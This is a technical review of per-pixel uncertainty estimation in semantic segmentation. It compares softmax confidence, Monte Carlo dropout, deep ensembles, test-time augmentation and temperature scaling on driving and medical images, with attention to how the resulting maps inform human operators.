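# Per-pixel uncertainty in semantic segmentation and its display to human operators

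## What a segmentation model outputs and what uncertainty per pixel means

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. In a street scene the classes might be road, pavement, car, pedestrian and sky; in a medical scan they might be tumour and everything else. A neural network trained for this task turns an image into a label map of the same size. Many medical scans are three-dimensional and are made up of voxels, the volume equivalent of pixels. A label map doesn't show which of its labels are likely to be wrong, so researchers pair it with an uncertainty map, which holds one number per pixel indicating how much to trust the label. The uncertainty map is intended for an operator, who might be a clinician checking a contour before radiotherapy, an annotator cleaning up labels, a driver, or someone supervising a vehicle or robot remotely.

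Several quantities are called uncertainty, and an operator who mistakes one for another will check the wrong parts of the image.

### From image to class probabilities

SegNet, a network for labelling road and indoor scenes, has a typical structure. Its encoder layers filter the image and shrink it step by step, so the deeper layers respond to shapes and their surroundings, not just edges and corners. A decoder then enlarges the result to the original resolution, and a final classifier computes one score per class for every pixel. For CamVid, a road-scene dataset with 11 classes and images resized to 360 by 480 pixels, the network outputs 11 scores for each of an image's 172,800 pixels.

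Newer networks compute the class distribution at each pixel differently. Mask2Former, which *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) used to study uncertainty in driving scenes, outputs a fixed number of candidate objects, each with a soft mask and a set of class probabilities. Weighting the class probabilities by the masks and summing over the candidates gives the distribution at each pixel.

The step from scores to probabilities is the softmax function. If z(c) is the score of class c, its probability is

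p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

A pixel's label is the class with the highest probability. The uncertainty score that takes the least computation is one minus that probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (Ziaee and Ovens, 2026) lists this score among the methods that need only one pass through the network.

The softmax probability doesn't show how well a pixel fits a class in absolute terms, because it depends only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, scores of 9 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.982, and so do scores of −1 and −5. A pixel that fits "road" very well can therefore get the same probability as one that fits no listed class well but fits "road" a little less badly than the rest. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) wrote in *Bayesian SegNet* that softmax gives relative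 probabilities between classes and no overall measure of the model's uncertainty.

Training produces one set of weights, but many others would have fitted the training images about as well, and another set might have given this pixel a different label. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) distinguishes this uncertainty about the parameters from ambiguity in the data. A single network's class probabilities can capture the ambiguity but not the uncertainty about the parameters. The probabilities may also be too high overall, which is a fault of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

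The highest probability can still be useful. Smith and Ferrie found that a plain network with no repeated predictions was adequate for some purposes. Some of the more elaborate methods did worse than the plain network in one of their tests, which involved identifying badly segmented images when the network also had to separate one car from the next. High values are hard to interpret, however, because a pixel with a probability of 0.98 may show ordinary tarmac or something the training data did not prepare the network for.

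### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from problems in the data, such as blur, noise, or boundaries that experts disagree on. More training images of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable training data could reduce it.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, illustrated both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the outlines of objects and on distant objects, where the image does not determine a pixel's class. In one failure case, the network missed a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty was high there but aleatoric uncertainty was not. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, used a public collection of lung CT scans in which four raters had outlined each nodule. Where the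 outlines differ, the uncertainty is aleatoric. *ValUES* induced epistemic uncertainty by training a network on nodules of one texture type and testing it on another.

The distinction is older than its use in segmentation, but the first uncertainty maps from deep segmentation networks did not use it. Bayesian SegNet, which Kendall and colleagues presented in 2015 as the first deep-learning framework of its kind, ran SegNet many times on the same image with random units switched off. The average of the outputs gave each pixel's label, and their variance, averaged over the classes, gave its uncertainty. On CamVid, the labels were correct for 86.7 per cent of all pixels and for 99.7 per cent of the least uncertain tenth. Uncertainty tended to be high at class boundaries, on distant or half-hidden objects, and on things that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians. The paper called all of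 this "model uncertainty", although uncertainty at boundaries and on distant objects would count as aleatoric under the 2017 paper's definitions.

Kendall and Gal also tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty behave as their definitions require. They trained networks on a quarter, half and all of the CamVid training set. The epistemic measure fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36 thousandths, while the aleatoric measure showed no trend (0.106, 0.156 and 0.111). On photographs of indoor rooms, the fully trained network's epistemic measure rose to 11.8 thousandths, almost nine times its value on street scenes. The network trained on a quarter of the street images scored 10.9 thousandths on the same rooms, so training on more street scenes did not reduce epistemic uncertainty on indoor ones.

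They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar input. Their depth estimation results support this, but their segmentation results support it less well, because the aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 on streets to 0.264 indoors. These figures still show a difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it is a difference of degree.

Specialists disagree on where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as the reference for aleatoric uncertainty. Ziaee and Ovens also class ambiguous annotation as aleatoric, yet they list variability between observers among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. Both views have some merit. If raters differ because the scan is blurred, further labelling will not help, but if they differ because they follow different contouring habits,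 a clearer protocol might.

### The measures, worked on three pixels

Measuring the two kinds separately requires more than one prediction for the same image. These predictions, or samples, can come from running one network repeatedly with random changes or from training several networks. Given T samples, let pₜ(c) be the probability of class c at a given pixel in sample t, and let m(c) be the average of pₜ(c) over the samples. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, reaching 0.693 for two classes and 2.40 for eleven.

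| Measure | Formula at one pixel | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | H(m) | Total uncertainty |
| Expected entropy | (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) | Aleatoric part |
| Mutual information | H(m) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) | Epistemic part |
| Standard deviation, class c | √[ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)² − m(c)² ] | Spread between samples |

Predictive entropy averages the samples and then takes the entropy, so it is high whenever the average spreads probability across several classes, whatever the reason. Expected entropy takes the entropy of each sample and then averages, so it is high only when the individual samples spread probability in this way. Subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy gives the mutual information, which reflects disagreement between the samples. The standard deviation also captures this disagreement, and more directly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion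 to explain why variance-based scores come close to mutual information in practice.

Take three pixels with two possible classes, road and pavement.

| Pixel | Samples (road/pavement) | Highest average probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5/0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half 0.99/0.01, half 0.01/0.99 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.49 |
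| C | all 0.99/0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel A might lie on a worn kerb, where every sample is equally undecided between two classes. At pixel B, each sample is nearly certain, but half of them favour one class and half the other, as one would expect on a surface that rarely appeared in the training images. A map of predictive entropy gives both pixels the same colour, while a map of mutual information or of standard deviation across samples highlights only pixel B.

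Pixel C is blank on every map, but its label may still be wrong, because the formulas measure how the samples differ from one another, not whether they are correct. Samples usually share their training images, list of classes and much of their architecture, so an error caused by any of these will appear in all of them. Kendall and Gal open their paper with the fatal crash of May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and suggest that assigning high uncertainty to the error might have averted the crash. That might have worked if the samples had differed, but if they had all given "sky" a probability of 0.99, the map would have been blank there too.

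Real pixels mostly fall between these cases, where the formula keeps the epistemic part small. If one of two samples gives pavement a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.10, a tenfold difference, the mutual information is only 0.022, while the expected entropy is 0.191. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If five samples are each certain but don't all agree, the predictive entropy is at least 0.50, the value when one differs from the other four. Any pixel with a lower but non-zero predictive entropy must therefore have at least one sample that splits its probability between classes, and the formula counts that sample's entropy as aleatoric. When predictive entropy is close to zero, as it is for most pixels of a confident network, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic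 part. The full shape of this limit has been proved for two classes, but for more classes it remains a conjecture supported by simulations.

Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller, and its estimate rises on average as samples are added. So a threshold chosen on maps made from five samples is not equivalent to the same threshold on maps made from fifty.

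In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods on lung CT, MRI of nasopharyngeal tumours and photographs of the retina. In every combination with an epistemic component, the average epistemic uncertainty was less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty, even on images that differed from the training data. A map of total uncertainty from such a model therefore mostly shows aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part did not help.

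Small values can still rank images well, and the evidence for the split is stronger for this use. Kahl and colleagues found that epistemic measures were better than the others at picking out images unlike the training data, and mutual information was clearly the best for that purpose among the 11 measures that Smith and Ferrie compared. The claim about individual pixels held up poorly. The separation worked on the artificial spheres and cubes of *ValUES*, but on the lung scans the epistemic measures often tracked disagreement between raters, which they should not reflect. The measure therefore does not justify a display that labels a patch of a real scan "the model has not learned this".

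### Overlap scores and the operator's choices

Researchers measure the quality of the label map separately, by its overlap with a reference segmentation, usually one drawn by hand. Let P be the set of pixels that the model assigns to a class, and R the set that belongs to that class in the reference.

IoU = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

Dice = 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the predicted and reference regions by the total area they cover together. Dice divides the shared area by the average size of the two regions. Both range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the model marks 100 pixels as tumour, the reference also marks 100, and 80 coincide, IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and Dice is 80/100, or 0.80. For a single region, Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank segmentations in the same order, but an IoU of 0.80 is a better result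 than a Dice of 0.80. Driving research mostly reports the mean IoU over the classes, and medical research mostly reports Dice.

Neither score uses the uncertainty map. Ziaee and Ovens point out that a model can segment accurately overall and still be overconfident in the regions it gets wrong. A high average can also hide a serious error, because missing a pedestrian who covers forty pixels barely changes an overlap score computed over thousands of pixels.

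An operator who sees both maps can accept the labels, correct them, take over the task from the system, or send the case to someone else for review. Each choice requires different information from the uncertainty map. A clinician redrawing a contour needs to know where to look, to within a few voxels. The decision to send a scan for review applies to the whole scan, and Kahl and colleagues doubt that deferring individual pixels to a human has any plausible use. A driver who has to take over needs a warning early enough to act on and has no time to study a coloured overlay.

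The kind of uncertainty should also affect the choice. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) links persistent ambiguity to review or to withholding a prediction, and treats epistemic uncertainty as a sign of ignorance that could be reduced. The difference may be sharper for the operator. When four radiologists have drawn four different outlines, a fifth opinion adds another defensible outline but does not settle which is correct. In contrast, anyone who looks can see a footpath that the network missed because it lacked training. If so, the operator can add the most where epistemic uncertainty is high, which is also the component that current measures isolate least reliably.

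Operators accept a segmentation by default when nothing prompts one of the other three responses. If every sample labels a lesion as background with probability 0.99, the clinician will accept that error along with the rest of the scan unless they find the lesion without using the map.

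## Estimating uncertainty by repeated prediction

An ordinary network gives the same output each time it runs on the same image, so repeated prediction needs a source of variation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network, a deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately, and test-time augmentation alters the image. All three methods use the same formulas to calculate uncertainty, so their maps look alike on a screen. However, the predictions disagree for different reasons in each method, and an error that shows up with one may not show up with another.

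### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique. In a dropout layer, each unit outputs zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and a new random selection of units drops out at every training step. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Software normally turns the layer off when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train one network with dropout layers in place.
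2. At test time, keep the dropout layers active and leave everything else in its usual test mode. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, froze the normalisation layers for this reason.
3. Pass the same image through the network T times, with a fresh random selection of units switched off each time.
4. At every pixel, average the T class distributions and take the class with the highest average as the label.
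5. At every pixel, compute the predictive entropy, the mutual information or the variance of the T distributions. These values form the uncertainty map.

Published methods differ considerably in where they place dropout, the rate they use and the number of passes they run. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues, 2025) places dropout inside the network's repeated blocks and uses ten passes. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) also uses ten passes, but with a single dropout layer near the output at a rate of 20 per cent. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) places dropout after the decoder at a rate of 30 per cent and runs 30 passes.

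The placement of dropout matters more than these papers' brief descriptions suggest. Maganti and Gowda compared dropout just before the output with dropout spread over many layers, and the output-only version was weaker in every matched comparison. Dropout confined to the deepest layers was often better than dropout spread over many layers. Output-only dropout is probably weaker because it disturbs only the last step of the computation. If the encoder has already turned a lesion into features that look like healthy tissue, every pass starts from those same features.

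*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tried several rates on DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network. Higher rates improved calibration but worsened segmentation, and the study settled on 10 per cent, the rate originally used to train the network.

Random error in the averages shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, T, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. Maganti saw little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes.

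### The Bayesian argument and its critics

The case for dropout as more than a convenient source of noise comes from Bayesian statistics. Instead of relying on one set of weights w, a Bayesian prediction averages over all possible sets, weighting each by its probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute p(w | D) exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(w), chosen to minimise

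−Σᵢ ∫ q(w) ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The sum runs over the training examples and is small when weights drawn from q predict the training labels well. The KL term measures how far q is from p(w), the distribution assumed before training. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) uses a q in which each layer has one learned weight matrix with units randomly switched off. Drawing weights from this q is the same as applying dropout, so ordinary dropout training fits q, and the average over T passes estimates the integral.

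The derivation takes the dropout rate as given, although the rate partly determines how widely the samples spread. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Ensemble Model Generation for Uncertainty Estimation with Bayesian Approximation in Segmentation* that the method assumes the rate is well tuned to the training data.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) raise the more fundamental objection that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original one. On problems simple enough to solve exactly, they found that the dropout distribution gave the true model zero probability. It also had several separate peaks that came from the design of dropout, not from the true distribution.

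Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout uncertainty increases where there is no training data. They fitted a curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian benchmarks correctly gave wider error bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout band stayed about equally wide everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, dropout variance was again nearly constant, even across a hole in the data where the predictions were badly wrong.

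These were small networks fitting simple functions, and the result does not fully carry over to segmentation. Kendall and Gal's epistemic measure, which also came from dropout, rose sharply on indoor rooms. But a change of the whole scene is a much larger difference than one unfamiliar object on an otherwise ordinary road, and the unfamiliar object is more like the gap in the curve. The Bayesian derivation therefore does not guarantee that a dropout map will be bright wherever training data were lacking, so this has to be tested on the network in question.

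### Deep ensembles

Djupskås and colleagues also combined networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions differed most where data were missing, and the combined error band came closest to the Bayesian benchmarks when the researchers did not use dropout.

A deep ensemble applies this idea to full-sized networks. The developer trains K networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights and usually its own ordering of the training images. K is usually small; Maganti and Gowda used five. At test time each network processes the image once, and the averaging and uncertainty formulas are the same as for dropout. The networks make similar predictions where the training labels largely determine the answer, but training does not force their predictions to match elsewhere, so differences between them mark regions where the data did not determine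 the answer.

Training K networks takes K times as much computation as training one, but developers of medical models have often already trained several for five-fold cross-validation. They divide the images into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts, to measure accuracy on the part left out. Musah and colleagues used this scheme. Keeping the five networks provides an ensemble with no further training. Any two of the networks share three quarters of their training images, so their disagreement reflects both the choice of data and the random initialization.

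The saving has two drawbacks. Each network learns from only 80 per cent of the images, and each image was used to train four of the five networks, so a fair test of the ensemble needs images from outside the collection. Duplicate images make the testing problem worse. Musah and colleagues found repeated images in BUSI, a public breast ultrasound collection. Cross-validation gave an average Dice of 0.751 on the full collection and 0.721 after a radiologist kept only one image from each duplicated pair.

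In other variants, the samples share parts of the network. Landgraf and colleagues attached ten decoders to one encoder and updated one decoder at a time during training. On Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes, this had the best calibration and uncertainty scores of the methods they compared, with slightly lower IoU and much slower inference than a single pass. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of an 11-block network and built each sample by picking every block from one copy or the other, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible networks while storing only two. In the Landgraf design, an error in the shared encoder reaches every decoder.

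### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation works with any trained network, including one without dropout layers. Let f be the network and let τ₁ to τ_K be alterations of the image x, such as a left-right flip. The average prediction is

m(x) = (1/K) Σₖ τₖ⁻¹( f( τₖ(x) ) )

The inverse τₖ⁻¹ undoes the alteration on the output. For example, after the network processes a mirrored image, software flips the class probabilities back so that each lines up with its original pixel. The variation among the K realigned outputs gives the uncertainty map.

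Maganti used six versions of each retinal photograph: the original, two flips, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These transformations only move pixels, so they add no blur from resampling, and they suit blood vessels, which can run in any direction. Road scenes have a right way up, and a network that segments upright streets well may segment upside-down ones poorly. Landgraf and colleagues warn that vertical flips may overstate uncertainty for this reason, although including them worked best in their tests. Smith and Ferrie used left-right flips and rescaling to 0.8 and 1.25 times the original size. Adding noise sharply reduced performance, probably because the network had not been trained with it, so they rejected it.

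Papers interpret the resulting uncertainty differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) follows earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who treat the alterations as simulating how the image might have been acquired, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. Maganti describes the method as a test of whether the output is stable under changes that should not matter. This description fits flips and rotations better, since neither imitates blur or scanner noise. The formula for mutual information is the same wherever the samples come from, but when they come from altered images, it does not necessarily measure epistemic uncertainty.

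| Method | What differs between samples | What disagreement suggests | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Active units in one network | The label depends on a few units | Errors that persist whichever units are off |
| Deep ensemble | All the weights | Training data left the label open | Errors learned from shared data or labels |
| Test-time augmentation | The image | The label depends on orientation or size | Errors repeated in every altered version |

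### Comparisons with equal and unequal numbers of passes

Maganti compared dropout with augmentation on retinal images. The study scored each uncertainty map by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one (chance is 0.5). Six augmented images scored 0.881 and ran 3.1 times as fast as 30 dropout passes, which scored 0.722. These results favor augmentation but don't settle the choice, because the dropout layer sat just before the output, a placement that later turned out to be weak.

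Maganti and Gowda repeated the comparison six months later with dropout in many layers and the same number of passes for both methods. Augmentation still did better in all 24 comparisons, across four datasets, three numbers of passes and two uncertainty measures, but its lead was much smaller, between 0.004 and 0.065. They then gave dropout 50 passes and added ensembles of five networks. The AUROC values below use variance as the uncertainty measure.

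| Dataset | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | Augmentation, 6 versions | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (retinal vessels) | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| FIVES (retinal vessels) | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Kvasir (bowel polyps) | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

With 50 passes, dropout caught up with augmentation on DRIVE and surpassed it on FIVES. The ensemble did better than augmentation on FIVES and ISIC, clearly worse on DRIVE, and not significantly differently on Kvasir. DRIVE had only 16 training images, which might explain the ensemble's poor result there, but the experiment did not vary the amount of data. The ensemble's column also does not compare uncertainty methods alone, because an ensemble produces different segmentations from a single network and so has different errors to detect.

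On a driving benchmark, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared ensembles of four networks against ten dropout passes. The ensembles were best on most metrics, but they were less well calibrated than a single plain network. Better segmentation and better ranking of errors therefore do not ensure that pixels labelled with 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time.

### Time, training and memory at ten frames per second

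Suppose a vehicle's camera delivers ten frames per second, leaving 100 milliseconds for each, and one pass through the network takes 20 milliseconds, 15 for the encoder and 5 for the decoder. These times are invented. The network has 29.5 million parameters, the number that Lee and colleagues give for Bayesian SegNet, and each takes four bytes.

| Method | Passes per frame | Time per frame | Training runs | Memory for weights |
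|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 20 ms | 1 | 118 MB |
| Augmentation, 6 versions | 6 | 120 ms | 1 | 118 MB |
| Dropout throughout, 10 passes | 10 | 200 ms | 1 | 118 MB |
| Dropout throughout, 30 passes | 30 | 600 ms | 1 | 118 MB |
| Dropout in decoder only, 10 passes | 1 encoder, 10 decoder | 65 ms | 1 | 118 MB |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 100 ms | 5 | 590 MB |
| Ensemble of 5, 3 dropout passes each | 15 | 300 ms | 5 | 590 MB |

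The ensemble uses up the whole interval. Ten full dropout passes take two frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres; during 30 passes, it travels 8.3 metres. Decoder-only dropout fits because the encoder runs only once, but this leaves the deeper layers without dropout, and Maganti and Gowda often found dropout most useful there. Augmentation has to run the encoder every time because each version is a different image.

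A designer could also update the uncertainty map less often than the labels. One plain pass per frame leaves 80 milliseconds free, so ten full dropout passes would fit into the spare time of three frames. The map would then lag behind the labels, so a pedestrian who had just stepped into view would not yet appear in it.

Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait if the hardware has the capacity, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that limited devices may not. Storing the outputs also takes memory. One set of probabilities for 19 classes at Cityscapes resolution (2,048 by 1,024 pixels) occupies about 159 MB, and ten sets occupy 1.6 GB. If the passes run one after another, the program can avoid storing every set by keeping only running totals of the probabilities and the entropies, which are enough to compute mutual information at the end.

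These delays matter little for a scan that a clinician will open an hour later, but they matter more in ultrasound, where the operator watches the image while moving the probe. Musah and colleagues report a 10- to 25-fold slowdown from their dropout and ensemble methods and regard it as an obstacle to real-time use.

### The U-SEG study of driving scenes

Most comparisons change several things at once, such as the dataset and the network, so readers cannot tell which change made the difference. Smith and Ferrie built U-SEG to vary them separately. They used Mask2Former throughout and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

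| Variable | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Cityscapes (real streets) and VIPER (simulated streets), with each model also tested on the other dataset |
| Backbone (the feature-extracting part) | ResNet50, Swin-B, DINOv2 |
| Task | Semantic segmentation, and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects |
| Source of samples | 39 configurations, including a plain network |
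| Merging of samples | 3 methods |
| Uncertainty measure | 11 |
| Reduction to one value per image | Over the whole image or over patches |
| Use of the uncertainty | Finding badly segmented images, finding images with unfamiliar objects, calibration |

The study used up to 20 samples in total, drawn from dropout, augmentation, up to five earlier video frames aligned with the current one, and combinations of these. It applied dropout at a rate of 10 per cent in only one part of the decoder. The study calls any such set of samples an ensemble, but it did not test separately trained networks, so its results do not show how deep ensembles compare with the other methods.

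The effect of repeated prediction depended heavily on what the uncertainty was used for. For finding badly segmented images, results ranged from roughly 15 per cent worse to 5 per cent better than the plain network's. For detecting unfamiliar objects, gains reached about 50 per cent. Calibration varied most, from gains of around 75 per cent to losses above 100 per cent, meaning that the calibration error more than doubled. The heavy losses occurred in panoptic segmentation, where a pixel counts as correct only if it is also assigned to the right object.

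No dataset or backbone gave a dependable improvement. DINOv2, a large pretrained model, had no consistent advantage, but the researchers had trouble training it on these datasets. On Cityscapes its mean IoU was 75.2 per cent, against 77.4 for the much older ResNet50. When models trained on one dataset labelled the other, absolute performance fell sharply. Uncertainty estimates from repeated prediction were often still better than the plain network's, so a relative gain does not show that the segmentation is good enough to use.

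Mixing sources improved calibration in semantic segmentation. Elsewhere the combination mostly performed like a rough average of its parts, and augmentation alone was often as good. Earlier video frames did very well at detecting unfamiliar objects, but the test favoured them because the researchers used images with an object inserted into the current frame only, which made disagreement with earlier frames almost certain. A real obstacle that had been in view for a second would not produce this contrast. Adding more frames also made it harder to find badly segmented images, because alignment errors built up.

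The method of merging the samples also affected the results. Mask2Former lists its candidate objects in no fixed order, so the fourth candidate in one sample may correspond to the twenty-first in the next. Matching candidates by the similarity of their masks worked best. Averaging inside the decoder was the fastest method but gave worse segmentations and uncertainty estimates. Processing time was roughly proportional to the number of samples.

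The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. For the two detection tasks, Smith and Ferrie selected the best uncertainty measure for each configuration after seeing the results. They could choose from 11 measures for their preferred merging method but only six for the plain network, so repeated prediction had more chances to do well. They advise starting with the plain network in a non-critical setting, and the spread of their results supports that.

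### Dropout, an ensemble and both on breast ultrasound

Musah and colleagues compared ten dropout passes, an ensemble of five networks, and the same ensemble with three dropout passes per network. They averaged the results over 256 ultrasound cases containing about 83 million pixels. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy.

| Method | Mean predictive entropy | Mean mutual information | Calibration error | Pixels correct |
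|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.0367 | 95.95% |
| Ensemble | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.0300 | 96.07% |
| Both | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.0303 | 96.04% |

Combining the methods took three times as many passes as the ensemble alone and raised both uncertainty measures, but it did not improve calibration or accuracy. The study's table marks lower entropy as better, which is misleading for a map meant to reveal errors. Dropout had the lowest entropy and the worst calibration.

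The dropout map was almost empty. About 4 per cent of pixels were wrong, and even if all the entropy had been on those pixels, their average would have been only about 0.22, the entropy of a two-class pixel with a confidence of 0.94. The typical wrong pixel must therefore have had fairly low uncertainty. The same calculation gives at most 0.53 for the ensemble, so its errors could have stood out more, though this does not prove that they did.

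Mutual information made up more than half of the ensemble's entropy, so the small epistemic share that Christensen, Dahl and colleagues found is not universal. Training the five networks on different parts of the data may have increased their disagreement.

Only 7 per cent of the pixels belonged to tumours, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have been right for 93 per cent of them. The calibration figures also mostly reflect easy background pixels.

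Segmentation was much worse on unfamiliar data. Networks trained and validated on the test collection's own images reached a Dice of 0.773, while networks trained on the cleaned BUSI images reached 0.486 on that collection. Musah and colleagues report that entropy and mutual information rose as accuracy fell, as they should, but give no figures for the rise. It is unclear whether a clinician would have noticed it on the map.

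### Choosing a method and recognising a bad choice

Repeated prediction should be judged against the plain network's own probabilities. Maganti and Gowda tested nine pairings of dataset and network, and uncertainty from augmentation ranked errors slightly better than these probabilities in seven and worse in two. If repeated prediction does no better on the developer's own validation images, there is no reason to run the extra predictions.

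When repeated prediction is worthwhile, the choice of method often depends on the resources available. Augmentation is the obvious candidate for a network that cannot be retrained, provided that the alterations resemble those used in training. A team that has kept its cross-validation models can try an ensemble immediately. Ensembles are also the stronger choice when unfamiliar input is the main worry, because their members differ in every weight. Dropout makes sense when there is time to train only one network and dropout can be used in its deeper layers. Comparisons should allow each method the same processing time, since giving one method 50 passes and another six can reverse their ranking.

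Some bad design choices are visible on the uncertainty map. Maganti describes dropout maps that mark large regions as somewhat uncertain without picking out the errors, which gives an operator little help. In that study the dropout layer removed whole feature channels just before the output, which disturbs every part of the image at once, so moving the layer deeper is a sensible first remedy. A nearly blank map can result from a low dropout rate, or from a network so well trained on flipped images that flipping changes nothing. Comparing the average entropy with the error rate, as in the ultrasound example, is a better check than stretching the colour scale, which would make variation easier to see without adding any information.

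Other faults appear only on a second run or a second dataset. If the bright regions of a dropout map move between two runs on the same image, T is too small. If the averaged labels are clearly less accurate than the labels from a single plain pass, the dropout rate is too high or an alteration is unsuitable. The most serious fault is that the samples share the same wrong labels. This is the case when Dice or IoU drops on scans from another hospital or streets in another country, but the uncertainty barely changes.

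## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass

A vehicle's segmentation network has to keep up with the stream of scans from its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Invascal*, Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) timed several uncertainty methods on lidar scans, all on the same graphics card. The plain network processed 70.8 scans per second, their single-pass method processed 64.9, and running 50 dropout passes per scan reduced the rate to 3.6. *SegWithU* (2026) gives a similar reason for using one pass on three-dimensional medical scans, where each additional pass has to cover the whole volume.

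A method that makes only one prediction per image has to estimate uncertainty from the class scores or from an extra output that the network learns to produce. Other designs compare the outputs of several decoders or experts inside one model. These are single-pass only in a loose sense, because each decoder or expert still has to run.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

Softmax probabilities come free with every prediction, but they are often too high, particularly on unfamiliar input, as *RADMI* (2026) notes. Temperature scaling lowers them after training by dividing every class score by one number, the temperature T:

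p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

Temperature scaling divides the network's class scores by a constant T before the softmax, leaving the network unchanged. For two classes with scores of 9 and 5, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the first class's probability from 0.982 to 0.881. The developer uses labelled images held out from training to pick the T that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the correct class. According to *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), overconfident networks yield a T above 1 in practice.

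The uncertainty map shows either one minus the highest class probability or the entropy of the class probabilities. Both mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty. Scores of −1 and −5 give the same result as 9 and 5, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores.

Dividing all of a pixel's class scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the pixel's label stays the same. Corrections that adjust each class separately are more flexible, but they can change the label. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where such a correction altered the predicted boundary of a brain tumour.

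Better calibration doesn't necessarily help an operator find errors. When Maganti applied temperature scaling to retinal images, with fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35, calibration barely changed and the selection of pixels for human review did not improve. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the pixels in the same order of uncertainty, so a rule that flags the most uncertain tenth still flags the same pixels. With more classes, the order can change. For example, a pixel with scores of 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.787, and one with scores of 1.2, 0 and −10 has a top probability of 0.769. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.576 and 0.644, which reverses the order of the two pixels.

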